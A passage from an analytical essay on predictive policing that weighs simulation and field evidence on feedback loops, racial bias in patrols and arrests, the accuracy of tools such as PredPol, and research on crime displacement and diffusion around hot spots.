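|---|---|---|---|
| Evenness across neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in police share | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |

PredPol's bias also grew fastest on most of the measures, while the one-year map usually changed slowest. This is probably because the programs weight recent crimes differently. Crimes discovered yesterday are a tiny part of a year-long map, but PredPol's formula gives them extra weight for several days. The extra weight helps PredPol follow fast-changing crime, and also makes it respond faster to its own patrols.

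A program that spreads officers out will tend to score well on accuracy whether or not it forecasts well, because under the detection rule the first officer in a neighbourhood catches half its crimes and the fourth adds only about six percentage points. Semsar and colleagues found that evenness across neighbourhoods went along with accuracy, most clearly with 400 officers, which is what this rule would produce. A real officer who detected half the crimes in a neighbourhood would be extraordinarily effective, so the simulation probably gives too much weight to the crimes officers discover and overstates the strength of the feedback loop. The eight settings all use the same city and the same part of 2019, so seven wins out of eight are much weaker evidence than seven wins in different cities.

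Other comparisons don't settle which method forecasts better. Akpinar and colleagues found that a simple moving average of past crime in each cell performed about as well as the self-exciting model in Bogotá. They also cite work by Barreras and colleagues in which kernel density maps did best on Bogotá data. *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling* (Dulce, Ramirez and Riascos, 2018) cites what appears to be the same work for the opposite result, that a simplified self-exciting model beat kernel density maps.

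In the Baltimore simulation, ordinary hot-spot mapping also produces a feedback loop. A city that cancels its predictive software and goes back to crime maps would still send officers to places partly because officers had found crime there before.

### Who got the extra police

In Baltimore, whether PredPol over-policed mostly Black neighbourhoods depended on which crimes it used, although the Oakland results had led many people to expect that it would. Its patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods over the 300 days when it used only aggravated assaults, but towards White ones in most settings when it used all crimes. In the all-crime runs, the neighbourhoods it over-policed most often were mostly White, among them Mount Vernon and Canton, but included Sandtown-Winchester, a Black neighbourhood. The two crime maps over-policed mostly Black neighbourhoods on the same data.

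These shifts make the racial gaps in the table harder to interpret. Whenever a gap narrowed, patrols were moving towards the group that had fewer police at the start. Some of the apparent improvements may therefore be the middle of a swing from one group to the other. Semsar and colleagues think a longer run might have shown the gap opening again in the other direction. They stopped at 300 days because changes in the underlying crime would have become hard to separate from the feedback.

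The Baltimore results do not refute Lum and Isaac, who argued that police records overstate crime in Black neighbourhoods. The Baltimore study counts a neighbourhood as over-policed if its share of officers exceeds its share of *recorded* crime, and it treats the city's records as a complete list of crimes, which the paper acknowledges is untrue. If Baltimore's records also overstate crime in Black neighbourhoods, the city could assign officers exactly in proportion to recorded crime and still over-police those neighbourhoods. Black neighbourhoods did receive more police on average in most of the simulations.

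The study also gives every neighbourhood the same crime-reporting rate, so the kind of error that Akpinar and colleagues found cannot arise. It classifies neighbourhoods by the race of their residents. Downtown, where most residents are White, drew some of the heaviest policing, but officers in a city centre stop whoever is on the street, including people who live elsewhere.

### Data or model

In HRDAG's replies to critics, Lum wrote that any reasonable machine-learning model would have made very similar predictions from the Oakland records. Akpinar and colleagues likewise traced the bias to the data, because two different models misplaced the hot spots in much the same way. Chapman and colleagues instead traced it to the model, while Semsar and colleagues concluded that both the data and the model matter.

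The disagreement is partly about what to call bias. In the Bogotá study, it means a map that is wrong on the first day, which only unequal reporting could have caused because the simulation had no patrols. The agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it seems, because both forecast from weighted averages of past crimes nearby, as Akpinar and colleagues point out. In the Kent study, bias means hot spots that form without any pattern in the underlying crime, as they did when crime was spread evenly. Those hot spots disappeared when the feedback was removed, so the formula could not produce them alone.

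The clearest test of the model's own effect is FRA's simulation of two areas with equal crime, where switching from recorded proportions to a naive Bayes classifier was enough to send every patrol to one area. A model can therefore do damage by itself, at least once the crimes that patrols discover are fed back to it as data. Still, FRA names unequal reporting and unequal visibility of crime as the main dangers, neither of which is a property of the model.

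Lum's claim therefore holds up better for early forecasts than for later ones. Models that learn from the same skewed records will mostly pick the same places at first, but their forecasts can then drift at different speeds, and in Baltimore sometimes in different directions. A department that buys a better model will still have reporting gaps in its data. If it cleans up its old records but keeps sending officers only to the highest-ranked places, its forecasts can still come to exaggerate crime there within a year, as FRA's did.

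### Crimes that happen whatever the police do

If the Baltimore records contain a car theft in Canton one night in March 2019, that theft takes place in every run of the simulation, whether the program sends no officers to Canton or ten. The officers affect only whether the theft is recorded in the simulation. They can't scare the thief off, and the thief can't steal a car in the next neighbourhood instead. Because the simulation is built without deterrence or displacement, running it more times or for longer would not reveal either effect.

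The records also reflect the patrols that actually took place. If a block had little crime in 2019 because Baltimore police were patrolling it, it still has little crime in the simulation after the program sends those officers elsewhere. A replay therefore understates the harm of withdrawing patrols. It also understates the benefit of adding them, because a measure based on detections omits prevented crimes. For offences that patrols deter, the loop will look stronger than it should, as it does in the urn model.

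Generating artificial crime does not solve this problem unless the crime responds to police. In FRA's simulations the true crime rates stay constant, and the Bogotá simulation does not include police. Semsar and colleagues list as a limitation that crime does not respond to police, but they still recommend that cities run such simulations before adopting a system.

A simulation can include these responses if someone writes rules for them. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026) does this for Bolivia. In its model, hot-spot policing lowers the risk of crime mainly in places where crime is concentrated, and moves some crime to untreated places. Victims' willingness to report depends partly on their trust in institutions. The model counts victims separately from reports, so a rise in reports is not automatically treated as a rise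 in crime. But the modellers have to decide how much crime moves when police arrive, and they can get a credible figure only from observations of real policing.

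## What has been observed in deployed systems

A feedback loop occurs in a police department when predictions change where officers patrol, the patrols change what enters the records, and the changed records alter later predictions. Runaway feedback also requires the gap between where officers patrol and where crime occurs to grow. Each of these conditions needs its own evidence. Field studies have mostly measured patrols and records, and they can't measure the gap because they take their crime figures from the police.

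### Whether officers follow the forecasts

In the Los Angeles trial, officers followed the program's predictions. Mohler and colleagues report that officers spent about 31 minutes a day in each of the program's boxes, and nearly as long in the boxes that analysts drew. But this was an experiment, and commanders encouraged officers to visit the boxes. According to The Markup, the city's inspector general later found logs in which officers stayed less than a minute at most of the predicted locations.

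Plainfield, New Jersey, bought the same software but hardly used it. Between February and December 2018, the software produced 23,760 predictions for the city. Officers entered the predicted area during the predicted shift in 129 cases, about one in 180, and city officials told The Markup that even those visits were coincidences. Because officers did not follow the predictions, the software could not have started a feedback loop, however skewed Plainfield's records were.

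The Markup analysed predictions that policing software had made for 38 agencies. Thirteen of the agencies replied to its questions, and 11 of those had stopped using the software. Police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, had never passed the predictions on to individual officers. The sheriff's office in Boone County, Indiana, looked at them for a general sense of where crime was happening. Only the police in Decatur, Georgia, said the software helped them decide where to patrol. The agencies that didn't reply may have used it more.

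In the eleven departments that also released arrest data, arrest rates in predicted areas were about the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day. The simplest explanation is that officers paid little attention to the forecasts, although patrols that prevented some arrests and led to others could have the same result.

A trial in Philadelphia tested how much effort police need to put into acting on a crime forecast. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, randomly assigned 20 police districts to four arrangements. In some districts, officers heard about the predicted areas at roll call and went there when they could. Others added either a marked car that patrolled only those areas or a plain-clothes crew in an unmarked car. The remaining districts carried on as usual without access to the forecasting software,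 HunchLab. The arrangements ran for eight hours a day, first for three months targeting property crime and then for three months targeting violent crime.

Only the marked car made a meaningful difference. Property crime in its areas was 31 percent lower than expected during the patrols and 40 percent lower in the eight hours after them. The roll-call briefing had no comparable effect, perhaps because officers had other work to do and did not visit the areas much more often. The areas were 500-foot squares with very few crimes, so the trial had little statistical power and the percentages are rough. Some results showed more violent crime than expected, which is unsurprising with such low counts.

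The unmarked patrols are the most likely to contribute to a feedback loop, because their crews can see offences without scaring offenders off. These patrols did not meaningfully reduce crime.

### What patrols add to the records and what they remove

Patrols increase recorded crime when officers discover offenses and reduce it when they deter them. Mohler and colleagues reported deterrence in Los Angeles. On days when officers had the program's map, every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the map's boxes was associated with about one fewer crime in the division. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week, or 7.4 percent. On days when officers had an analyst's map, the estimated reduction was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

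These estimates are weaker than they look, because the trial randomised which map officers used each day but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went to the boxes when they had time between calls, and they would have had less time on days with a lot of crime. More minutes in the boxes would therefore coincide with less crime even if the visits prevented nothing. It is safer to compare total crime on program days and analyst days. In the Foothill division there were 346 target crimes on 62 program days and 347 on 62 analyst days. In North Hollywood the daily averages were 8.7 and 8.9.

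In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, two of whom had founded PredPol, returned to the trial's data to study arrests. They acknowledge that the estimates are too imprecise to conclude that the program reduced crime more than the analysts did, although their introduction credits it with preventing twice as much crime as the analysts. A randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, of another place-based model found no meaningful drop in property crime, according to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*.

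Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference between program days and analyst days in the shares of arrested people who were Black, Latino or White, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests per division were also unchanged, or slightly lower in Southwest. But arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on program days, so the map mainly affected where officers made arrests.

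The paper attributes the doubling to the program's choice of boxes with more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same for both kinds of box in two divisions, and in Foothill they were lower in the program's boxes (8.5 percent against 14.9 percent). However, an officer who discovers an offence and arrests someone for it can add to both the arrest count and the crime count. If the crime figures include such discoveries, dividing arrests by crimes hides part of the effect that a feedback loop depends on.

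A natural experiment in another city gives a better estimate of the effect of a single box. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studied an unnamed US jurisdiction with more than a million residents, where PredPol placed its day-shift boxes using data on assaults, robberies, car thefts, car break-ins and calls about gunshots. On 20 November 2019, the department added residential and commercial burglary to the list, which moved the boxes. The software kept calculating boxes from the old list, but officers no longer saw them.

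Jabri could therefore compare the old boxes when officers received them and when they did not. The analysis adjusts for each cell's usual level of crime, its recent crimes, the district and date, and whether the cell also had a box under the new list. The table gives the results per 1,000 boxes per shift.

| Recorded incidents | Change when officers received the box | Standard error | Average in PredPol boxes | Used to place the boxes? |
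|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crime | −2.91 | 1.48 | 9.35 | Mostly |
| Calls about shots fired | +0.58 | 0.26 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Traffic incidents | +0.78 | 0.43 | 1.68 | No |

Serious crime fell by about 30 percent, while the two kinds of incident that depend more on someone noticing and reporting them rose. Officers in the area may hear shots and call them in, and residents may be more willing to call when they see a patrol car. The jurisdiction did not track its cars, so Jabri also relies on the extra calls as evidence that officers went to the boxes.

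All three estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for serious crime runs from almost 6 fewer crimes per 1,000 boxes to practically no change, and the one for traffic incidents includes zero. The increase in gunshot calls is larger than the average number of such calls in the boxes, so its size is unreliable. The comparison is also between seasons, because officers received the old boxes from May to November but not from November to March. Adjusting for district and date accounts for a general winter lull but not for one confined to the riskiest blocks. A second method, which compares cells just above and just below the estimated cut-off for a box, put the fall in serious crime at 64 percent, but the direction is more believable than the size.

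Unlike the Los Angeles paper, Jabri's found racial differences in arrests. When officers received a box, arrests for serious violent crime fell among White people but not among Black people. The difference was only marginally significant within the box and clearer when the analysis included the eight surrounding cells. Arrests of Black people in traffic incidents rose, again with marginal significance, while those of White people showed no clear change.

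These results are compatible with the Los Angeles ones. Brantingham and colleagues compared two maps that both sent officers to boxes, so they would have found no difference if every box had widened the racial gap by the same amount. They also counted arrests for all offences together. Jabri separated the offences and compared boxes that officers knew about with boxes they didn't, which comes closer to measuring the effect of a prediction.

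### From records to later forecasts

PredPol refitted its model every night, so any incident in its feed was bound to affect a later score. Jabri's estimates allow a rough calculation of how much boxes changed the number of recorded incidents. After 100 shifts with a box, a cell would have about 0.3 fewer serious crimes and about 0.06 more gunshot calls on record than it would have had without one. Of the 1,924 cells that had a box at some point in about nine months, only 6 percent had one for more than 100 day shifts, and almost half had one for fewer than six.

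Patrols in this city therefore probably changed a typical cell's record by much less than one incident, and mostly downwards. A lower count means a lower score, so the box tends to move elsewhere. This feedback loop works against concentration, but it can take officers away from a block because their visits were working. In the urn model, a 30 percent cut in crime from constant patrolling would prevent runaway feedback unless the busier area had more than about 1.4 times as much crime as the other.

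The loop could run the other way in a department that forecasts traffic offences, because Jabri's estimate for those is positive. The Markup found many predictions labelled "DUI/DWI/Traffic" in Piscataway, New Jersey. They probably had little influence on patrols, since the police chief said he had known when he took over that the software was "a useless tool".

It is unknown how heavily HunchLab's forecasts in Philadelphia depended on police records. Its model combined up to a year of recorded crime with features that patrols can't change, such as zoning and the distance to the nearest school, and learned how much weight to give each one. The log files that identified the relevant variables for each type of crime were no longer available when Ratcliffe and colleagues wrote their paper, because the software had changed owners.

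### Why the Los Angeles trial could not detect a long-run loop

The Los Angeles arrest results are not evidence against a feedback loop, because the program and the analysts made their maps from the same database. The trial assigned officers one of the two maps each day, and everything they recorded went into that database. If patrols on program days had skewed the records, the skew would have reached both maps and largely cancelled out of the comparison.

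The trial was also short compared with the 365 days of reports the model used. The longest run, in Southwest, lasted 239 days. Even at the end of that run, officers had followed the program on only about a third of the days used for the forecasts, so a slow feedback loop would barely have begun.

Brantingham and colleagues set out to measure the racial make-up of arrests, not a feedback loop, and arrests were not an input to the model. They did not examine how concentrated patrols became after long use, a limitation that Semsar and colleagues also raise in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. The Brantingham study supports the narrower conclusion that, over a few months and with burglary and vehicle crime as inputs, replacing an analyst's map with the program's did not noticeably change the racial make-up of arrests.

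A trial that could detect the loop would assign whole districts to one method for well over a year and train each district's model only on that district's records. It would also need a measure of crime that does not come from the police, such as a survey of victims. Philadelphia's trial assigned whole districts, but each phase lasted only three months.

### Concentrated forecasts and low hit rates

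The Markup's analysis of PredPol's predictions provides the largest body of evidence on what the software recommended. In most of the 38 jurisdictions it covered, the neighbourhoods with the most predictions had larger shares of Black, Latino and low-income residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In ten of the 38, the software predicted crime at public housing nearly every day. At the Sweet Union Apartments in Jacksonville, Texas, it predicted 3,276 assaults over 614 days, an average of five a day. Police made 31 arrests there in that time, four of them for assault or domestic violence. PredPol explained that the department had set up too many shifts and was receiving duplicate predictions.

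The most-targeted neighbourhoods also had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole in all 11 departments that supplied the data. In Salisbury, Maryland, the rate was nearly seven times as high.

A feedback loop could concentrate predictions in some neighbourhoods, but so could crime, or crime reporting, that had been just as uneven for years. Telling these explanations apart would require checking whether the predictions became more concentrated over time. The Markup instead totalled each neighbourhood's predictions over the whole period, which shows who would bear the burden if officers followed the software.

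The Markup's second investigation measured the software's accuracy. Plainfield was a good place to test it because officers almost never went to the boxes, so they could not have prevented the crimes that the software predicted. The Markup counted a prediction as correct if police recorded a crime of the right type in the right place during the right shift. By this measure, 0.6 percent of the predictions of robbery or aggravated assault were correct, as were 0.1 percent of the predictions of burglary. The software predicted 34 of the 336 crimes of the types it covered, about 10 percent.

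The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that the algorithm's predictions for Plainfield were right less than 1 percent of the time. The figure is accurate but less damning than it sounds, because hardly any block has a burglary in a given 12 hours. In the Los Angeles trial, which the company's founders regard as a success, officers received roughly 8,700 of the program's boxes, and at most 81 of them contained a target crime, also just under 1 percent. A fairer test is whether the boxes capture more crime than other boxes covering the same total area. In Southwest, on days when patrols were not based on the program's boxes, those boxes captured 4.7 percent of crimes, compared with 1.0 percent for boxes placed at random. The Markup judged the Plainfield predictions only slightly better than picking locations at random.

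The hit rate has little to do with the feedback loop. A forecast can change the records only if officers act on it, and even a fairly accurate one can do so if they follow it every day. When The Markup asked about the Plainfield results, SoundThinking replied that it had not bought the code for Geolitica's model, so the results can't be assumed to apply to SoundThinking's own product.

### People with scores

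The loop can be shorter in a person-based system. If recorded police contacts count towards a score, an officer may visit someone because their score is high, and recording the visit raises the score again, even if the person has done nothing in between.

Suppose that police put anyone with more than four recorded contacts a year on a list, and that for every two contacts a listed person has in one year, officers make one extra check the next, which also counts as a contact. Two men behave identically, but one lives on a heavily patrolled street and has five ordinary contacts a year, while the other has three. The first goes on the list and his total climbs towards ten a year, while the second stays at three. If the first man then moves to the second man's street, his ordinary contacts fall to three, but the checks keep his total at six or more. He therefore stays on the list and continues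 to receive extra checks, although he now lives on the same street as the second man and behaves the same way.

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes a 2013 pilot of Chicago's Strategic Subject List, in which the police department listed the people it estimated to be at highest risk of gun violence and referred them to local police. In 2017 the Chicago Sun-Times obtained the list's database and found that 85 percent of the people with the highest scores were Black men, some of whom had no record of violent crime. The high share of Black men could reflect who is exposed to shootings, who gets arrested, or both, and a single copy of the database isn't enough to tell which.

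The Markup cites a Tampa Bay Times investigation which found that deputies in Pasco County, Florida, went to check on people on the police list more than 12,500 times. At least one in ten of those people were minors, and many of the minors had only one or two previous arrests. The list clearly changed whom the police visited, but the count does not establish that the visits then raised anyone's score.

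The same uncertainty applies to LASER in Los Angeles, where the feedback loop would depend on whether police contacts with a person counted towards that person's ranking. To measure the loop in any of these programmes, a researcher would need dated records of scores and police contacts for the same people, and a comparison group whose scores the police never saw.

### Drivers whom the Border Patrol flags

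The Border Patrol programme that the Associated Press revealed in 2025 uses plate readers, which record passing cars whether or not an officer suspects the driver. A stop therefore does not add to a car's travel history the way an arrest adds to a block's crime history. The police still influence the data by choosing where to put the cameras and which cars to stop.

The reports from the Associated Press and 404 Media support the first part of a feedback loop, in which predictions lead to stops. It is not publicly known whether the results of those stops go back into the software.

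If search results go back into the system, finds would strengthen the patterns that led to them, while smugglers who drive in unremarkable ways would not show up in those results. If the results don't go back, the system avoids this loop but can't learn from its mistakes. A nurse who works odd shifts in two towns could trigger the same flag every month, however many times officers searched the car and found nothing.

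### What excluding arrests and drug offences achieves

PredPol's main answer to the feedback argument was that it relied on victims' reports. Brantingham and colleagues similarly argue that if a loop arises from reported crime, it leads police towards places where residents are asking for help. They add that pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or offences that depend on officers' discretion.

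A department that leaves arrests and drug offences out of its data removes the worst part of the problem, because the urn model's distortion is severe only when incidents discovered by police dominate the data. The company recommended leaving out drug offences but let its clients decide. In Piscataway alone, the software made nearly 9,600 predictions for drug-related offences. When The Markup raised such cases, the chief executive replied that police agencies decide for themselves how to use the software.

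Outsiders can also find it difficult to check whether a department has followed the advice. The crime reports that Plainfield released did not show whether an officer or a member of the public had reported each incident, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the data came from incidents that officers discovered.

Patrols still affect the data when arrests and drug offences are left out. Gunshot calls, which are neither, increased in Jabri's study when officers were given a box to patrol. Serious crimes decreased, which makes a patrolled block look safer than it would be without patrols. Officers can also discover an assault or a stolen car themselves, and the report then enters the data under an offence that the company considers safe to include.

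PredPol's chief executive said that poor, Black and Latino neighbourhoods received more prediction boxes because people there reported crime at a higher rate. Federal survey figures cited by The Markup show that White victims are less likely to go to the police than Black or Hispanic victims. His explanation may be correct and still describe a bias in the data, because unequal reporting can mislead a model, as it did in the Bogotá simulation.

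The exclusion also does not limit what officers do once they arrive. A box based entirely on burglary reports can still send a patrol car to a street where officers stop a driver for a broken tail light and find drugs. The place-based model would never receive that arrest, but it would still go on the driver's record, where a person-based system that counts arrests could use it.

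## Where crime goes when patrols increase

Jabri estimates that serious crime fell by about 30 percent in patrolled boxes, but the estimate does not show what the offenders did instead. A thief who sees a patrol car may give up for the day or steal a car two streets away, and the records for the patrolled box look the same either way. If the theft has only moved, the city gains nothing, and the model will raise the score of the box it moved to.

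### Forms of displacement

Criminologists classify displacement by what the offender changes. When a new dealer takes over an arrested dealer's corner, they call it replacement rather than displacement, because nobody has changed his behaviour to avoid the police. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for the US Department of Justice, summarises a review of 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects, in which researchers looked for displacement or diffusion of benefits 572 times.

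| What changes | Example | Times examined | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | A burglar works the next street | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | A robber turns to shoplifting | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | A thief takes vans instead of cars | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | A dealer delivers instead of standing on a corner | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | A thief waits until the patrol has gone | 31 | 36% | 16% |

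Overall, the evaluations found displacement in 26 percent of cases and diffusion in 27 percent. Diffusion was more common for place, the form that researchers examined most, but displacement was more common for the other four forms. Most of the projects reduced opportunities for crime in ways other than adding patrols, so the percentages are a loose guide to the effects of patrols.

Displacement is usually partial and sometimes an improvement. In one of Guerette's examples, a target area has 100 fewer crimes and a comparison area has 50 more, a net reduction of 50. A drug market that moves from a residential street to a remote site does less harm to the neighbours. Displacement can also make things worse, for instance if offenders turn to more serious crimes or concentrate on fewer victims.

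### Why crime may fall nearby

Offenders often can't tell where a patrolled area ends, so they may avoid the surrounding streets too. They may also have nowhere equally good to go. A street drug market, for example, may depend on poor lighting, an abandoned building for hiding drugs and a main road that brings customers past, and the next corner may have none of these.

In a trial in Peterborough, England, officers had difficulty staying inside their hot spots, and the evaluation found that crime had also fallen within 50 metres of them. Some of that fall may have come from officers patrolling the surrounding streets rather than from spillover. An evaluation in Glendale, Arizona, dealt with the same problem by counting as treated every street where officers had acted.

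### Target, buffer and control

Researchers usually measure spillovers by comparing three areas. The target gets the extra patrols. The buffer is a ring around it, where displaced crime or diffused benefits should appear. The control is a similar area far enough away to be unaffected, and researchers use its crime figures to estimate what would have happened without the extra patrols.

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*, combined the three into a single number, the weighted displacement quotient:

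$$\text{WDQ} = \frac{B_1/C_1 - B_0/C_0}{A_1/C_1 - A_0/C_0}$$

Here $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the numbers of crimes in the target, buffer and control, with subscripts 0 for before the patrols began and 1 for after. The denominator measures how far crime fell in the target relative to the control, and the numerator measures the same for the buffer.

Suppose crime falls from 100 to 80 in the target area and stays at 200 in the control area. The denominator is then 80/200 − 100/200 = −0.1. If crime in the buffer falls from 100 to 95, the numerator is −0.025 and the quotient is +0.25, which indicates diffusion, with crime falling a quarter as much in the buffer as in the target. If crime in the buffer instead rises to 105, the quotient is −0.25, which indicates displacement equal to a quarter of the crime prevented. A quotient below −1 would mean that crime rose more in the buffer than it fell in the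 target.

The result depends heavily on the choice of control. If crime in the control had risen to 220, the buffer's rise from 100 to 105 would have been smaller than expected, and the quotient would be +0.17, so the same five extra crimes would count as diffusion.

Bowers and Johnson say displacement can be attributed to the patrols only if crime fell in the target area, since otherwise there is nothing to displace. If crime barely fell there, the quotient's denominator is close to zero and the quotient can take almost any value.

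Researchers must also judge how wide to make the buffer. In *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing* (2011), Cahill drew two rings around redeveloped housing estates, one extending to 1,000 feet and the other from 1,000 to 2,000 feet, to see how far any effect reached. Cahill recommends the quotient for its simplicity but warns that its results are only descriptive.

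That warning applies to the worked example. If crimes occur independently, a count of 100 varies by about 10 by chance, and the difference between two periods' counts varies by about 14. A change of five in the buffer is well within this range, so an evaluator couldn't distinguish +0.25 from −0.25. To tell a 5 percent change from chance by the usual standard, an evaluator would need roughly 3,200 crimes in the buffer in each period, and more if crimes come in clusters.

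The criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe asked Andrew Wheeler to work out confidence intervals for the quotient. Wheeler (2018) replied that it couldn't be done, and the two devised a replacement based on differences. Their test, described in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions* (Wheeler and Ratcliffe, 2018), uses the same kind of before-and-after counts but also estimates how much the result would vary by chance. In the worked example, target and buffer together have 25 fewer crimes if crime in the buffer falls and 15 fewer if it rises. Neither result would be convincing, because chance variation is about 20 even before allowing for the control.

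### Trials of hot spots policing

Police have tested hot spots policing far more often than predictive software, though both concentrate officers on small places with a lot of recorded crime. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, searched for studies up to February 2017 and found 65, containing 78 tests. In 62 of the tests, crime or disorder fell noticeably at the treated places compared with the controls.

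The average reduction in crime was small by the Campbell review's standardised measure. A later recalculation, covering 60 tests and using a measure better suited to crime counts, put it at 16 percent, about twice what the older measure implied. These figures cover only the treated places. The average effect in the review's journal articles was more than three times that in studies from other sources, such as published reports, dissertations and working papers. This suggests that disappointing results are less likely to appear in journals. The review's correction for this lowers the average by about a fifth.

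Braga and colleagues could analyse spillovers in 40 tests. They used one scale, on which positive numbers mean that crime fell around the target area (diffusion) and negative numbers mean that it rose (displacement). The average effect was +0.086, which is small but statistically significant. The effect was positive in 29 tests and negative in 11. Displacement was statistically significant only in a foot-patrol trial in Philadelphia (−0.057), where the patrols still prevented more violent crime than they displaced.

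One operation can reduce some crimes in nearby areas or at other times while increasing others. After a 28-day crackdown in Camden, New Jersey, violent crime, burglary and drug crime fell in the surrounding blocks, but vehicle crime rose. In Newark, intensive patrols were followed by fewer shootings and serious assaults but more robberies, both around the target area and outside patrol hours. Unlike robbery in Newark, property crime in the Philadelphia predictive policing experiment stayed low for eight hours after the marked car's shift.

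Most of the tests looked only for crime that had moved nearby, usually within a block or two, so they would not have detected a burglar who switched to another suburb. Braga and colleagues acknowledge that displacement can take so many forms that it is very hard to detect. The review is therefore good evidence that crime doesn't always move nearby, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't move further away.

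Most evaluations treat displacement as a side issue, but a 2006 study in Jersey City, New Jersey, by David Weisburd and colleagues was designed to find it. Police concentrated on one prostitution site and one drug site. According to Braga and colleagues' summary, the targeted crime fell by 45 percent at the first and 58 percent at the second, and it also fell in the surrounding one or two blocks. Fieldwork and interviews with arrested offenders confirmed that offenders had not moved into the surrounding area.

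The interviews make this stronger evidence than a count of crimes in a buffer. But there were only two sites, and both were markets, where sellers, unlike burglars, are tied to a place because their customers need to know where to find them. The study also started with a burglary site, but the researchers dropped it because the police did not do enough there. The Jersey City study therefore provides little evidence about burglary, one of the main offences PredPol was built to forecast.

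### The Bogotá experiment

In 2016, Bogotá ran a trial large enough to detect much smaller spillovers. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2017) describes how the city randomly assigned 1,919 street segments, each the length of street between two intersections, to extra patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. The services were mainly street-light repairs and rubbish collection. On 756 segments, patrol time rose from about 92 to 169 minutes a day for eight months. The city had no additional officers, so other streets in the same patrol area each lost about a minute. Arrests did not rise on the treated streets, so any effect had to come from offenders changing their behaviour rather than being locked up.

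The researchers looked for spillovers by grouping untreated streets by distance from the nearest treated street: within 250 metres, 250 to 500 metres, or more than 500 metres. Crime did not differ significantly between the two outer groups, so the researchers combined them into one control group.

The crime data were also unusual in that extra patrols could not inflate the figures by discovering more crime. Officers did not record offences they saw themselves. Except for homicides, a crime entered the official records only if the victim reported it at a police station. The records capture only about a fifth of all crimes, but a survey of some 24,000 residents found no sign that patrols changed people's willingness to report.

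Neither patrols nor services clearly reduced crime by themselves. Recorded crime fell substantially only on the 75 segments that received both. It fell there by 45.6 percent, according to *Micro Places*, the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's summary of the published article. Crime appeared to rise on streets within 250 metres, and most of the increase was in property crime. In a later version of *Place Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2 to 3 percent. They also report suggestive evidence that homicides and rapes fell by 5 percent across the city.

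The earlier version, whose totals differ slightly, breaks down the estimated change in recorded crime across the city over the eight months:

| Type of crime | Estimated change | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crime | +1,015 | −500 to +2,297 |
| Property crime | +1,384 | +153 to +2,453 |
| Violent crime | −369 | −955 to +161 |

These totals come from multiplying small effects by large numbers of streets. The extra patrols were associated with about 0.02 more crimes per nearby street, and there were 52,095 such streets. An error of 0.01 in the per-street estimate would change the total by more than 500 crimes.

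The central estimate is also too large to be displacement alone. The streets in the experiment averaged a little over one recorded crime each during the trial, so the 882 treated streets had roughly 1,000 in total. To push 1,000 crimes into the surrounding area, patrols and services would have had to clear nearly all crime from the treated streets. In the researchers' main model, they prevented practically none in total, so by Bowers and Johnson's condition there was nothing to displace. The confidence interval for all crime also includes a much smaller increase, or none.

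Santiago Tobón, one of the researchers, makes a good argument for taking spillovers seriously even when the estimates are imprecise. In an interview with Méndez Beck in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, he imagines 100 hot spots with ten crimes each. Police treat half of them, and crime there disappears. If each treated hot spot has 20 neighbouring streets and its ten crimes spread evenly among them, each street gains half a crime. A researcher would see a large fall at the treated hot spots and a statistically insignificant rise on the streets around them, and might report that crime had not moved, even though all the crime from the treated hot spots had moved to those streets.

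Tobón's example is a good reason to be cautious about small studies that find no displacement, but it doesn't establish that crime moved in Bogotá, where crime had not fallen dramatically in the first place. The trial is strong evidence that doubling ordinary patrols on these streets did not greatly reduce crime citywide, but only moderate evidence that it pushed property crime to nearby streets.

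### Why the results disagree

The median hot spots study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and Blattman and colleagues calculate that a study of that size can miss even fairly large spillovers. They also doubt the precision that some studies report. In an earlier edition of the Campbell review, 8 of 13 spillover estimates had a p-value below 0.001, although the median study among those eight had fewer than 30 treated places. Such low p-values are suspicious, but the direction of the results doesn't depend on them. If displacement and diffusion were equally likely and the tests were independent, 29 or more of 40 tests would favour diffusion less than 1 percent of the time.

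The two bodies of evidence are also more consistent than they look. On an index that combines recorded crime with residents' accounts, the Bogotá confidence interval for spillovers from patrols barely includes the average benefit found in that earlier review. The Bogotá results therefore make a benefit of that size unlikely there but don't rule it out.

**Buffer size.** Most earlier trials measured displaced crime only out to about 150 metres. A circle with a radius of 250 metres covers nearly three times the area of one with a radius of 150 metres, so a wider buffer could include displaced crime that falls outside a narrow one. However, if offenders had moved beyond the narrow buffer, crime inside it would normally have stayed the same, and the Campbell review found that crime in the buffers fell. Buffer size can explain that fall only if offenders left the buffer as well as the hot spot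 and went further away.

Braga and colleagues included the Bogotá trial in their review and criticised it. The trial's map shows many experimental streets next to each other, so patrols on one street probably affected crime on neighbouring control streets. The trial would overstate the benefit of patrols if crime moved to the control streets, and understate it if the benefit spread to them.

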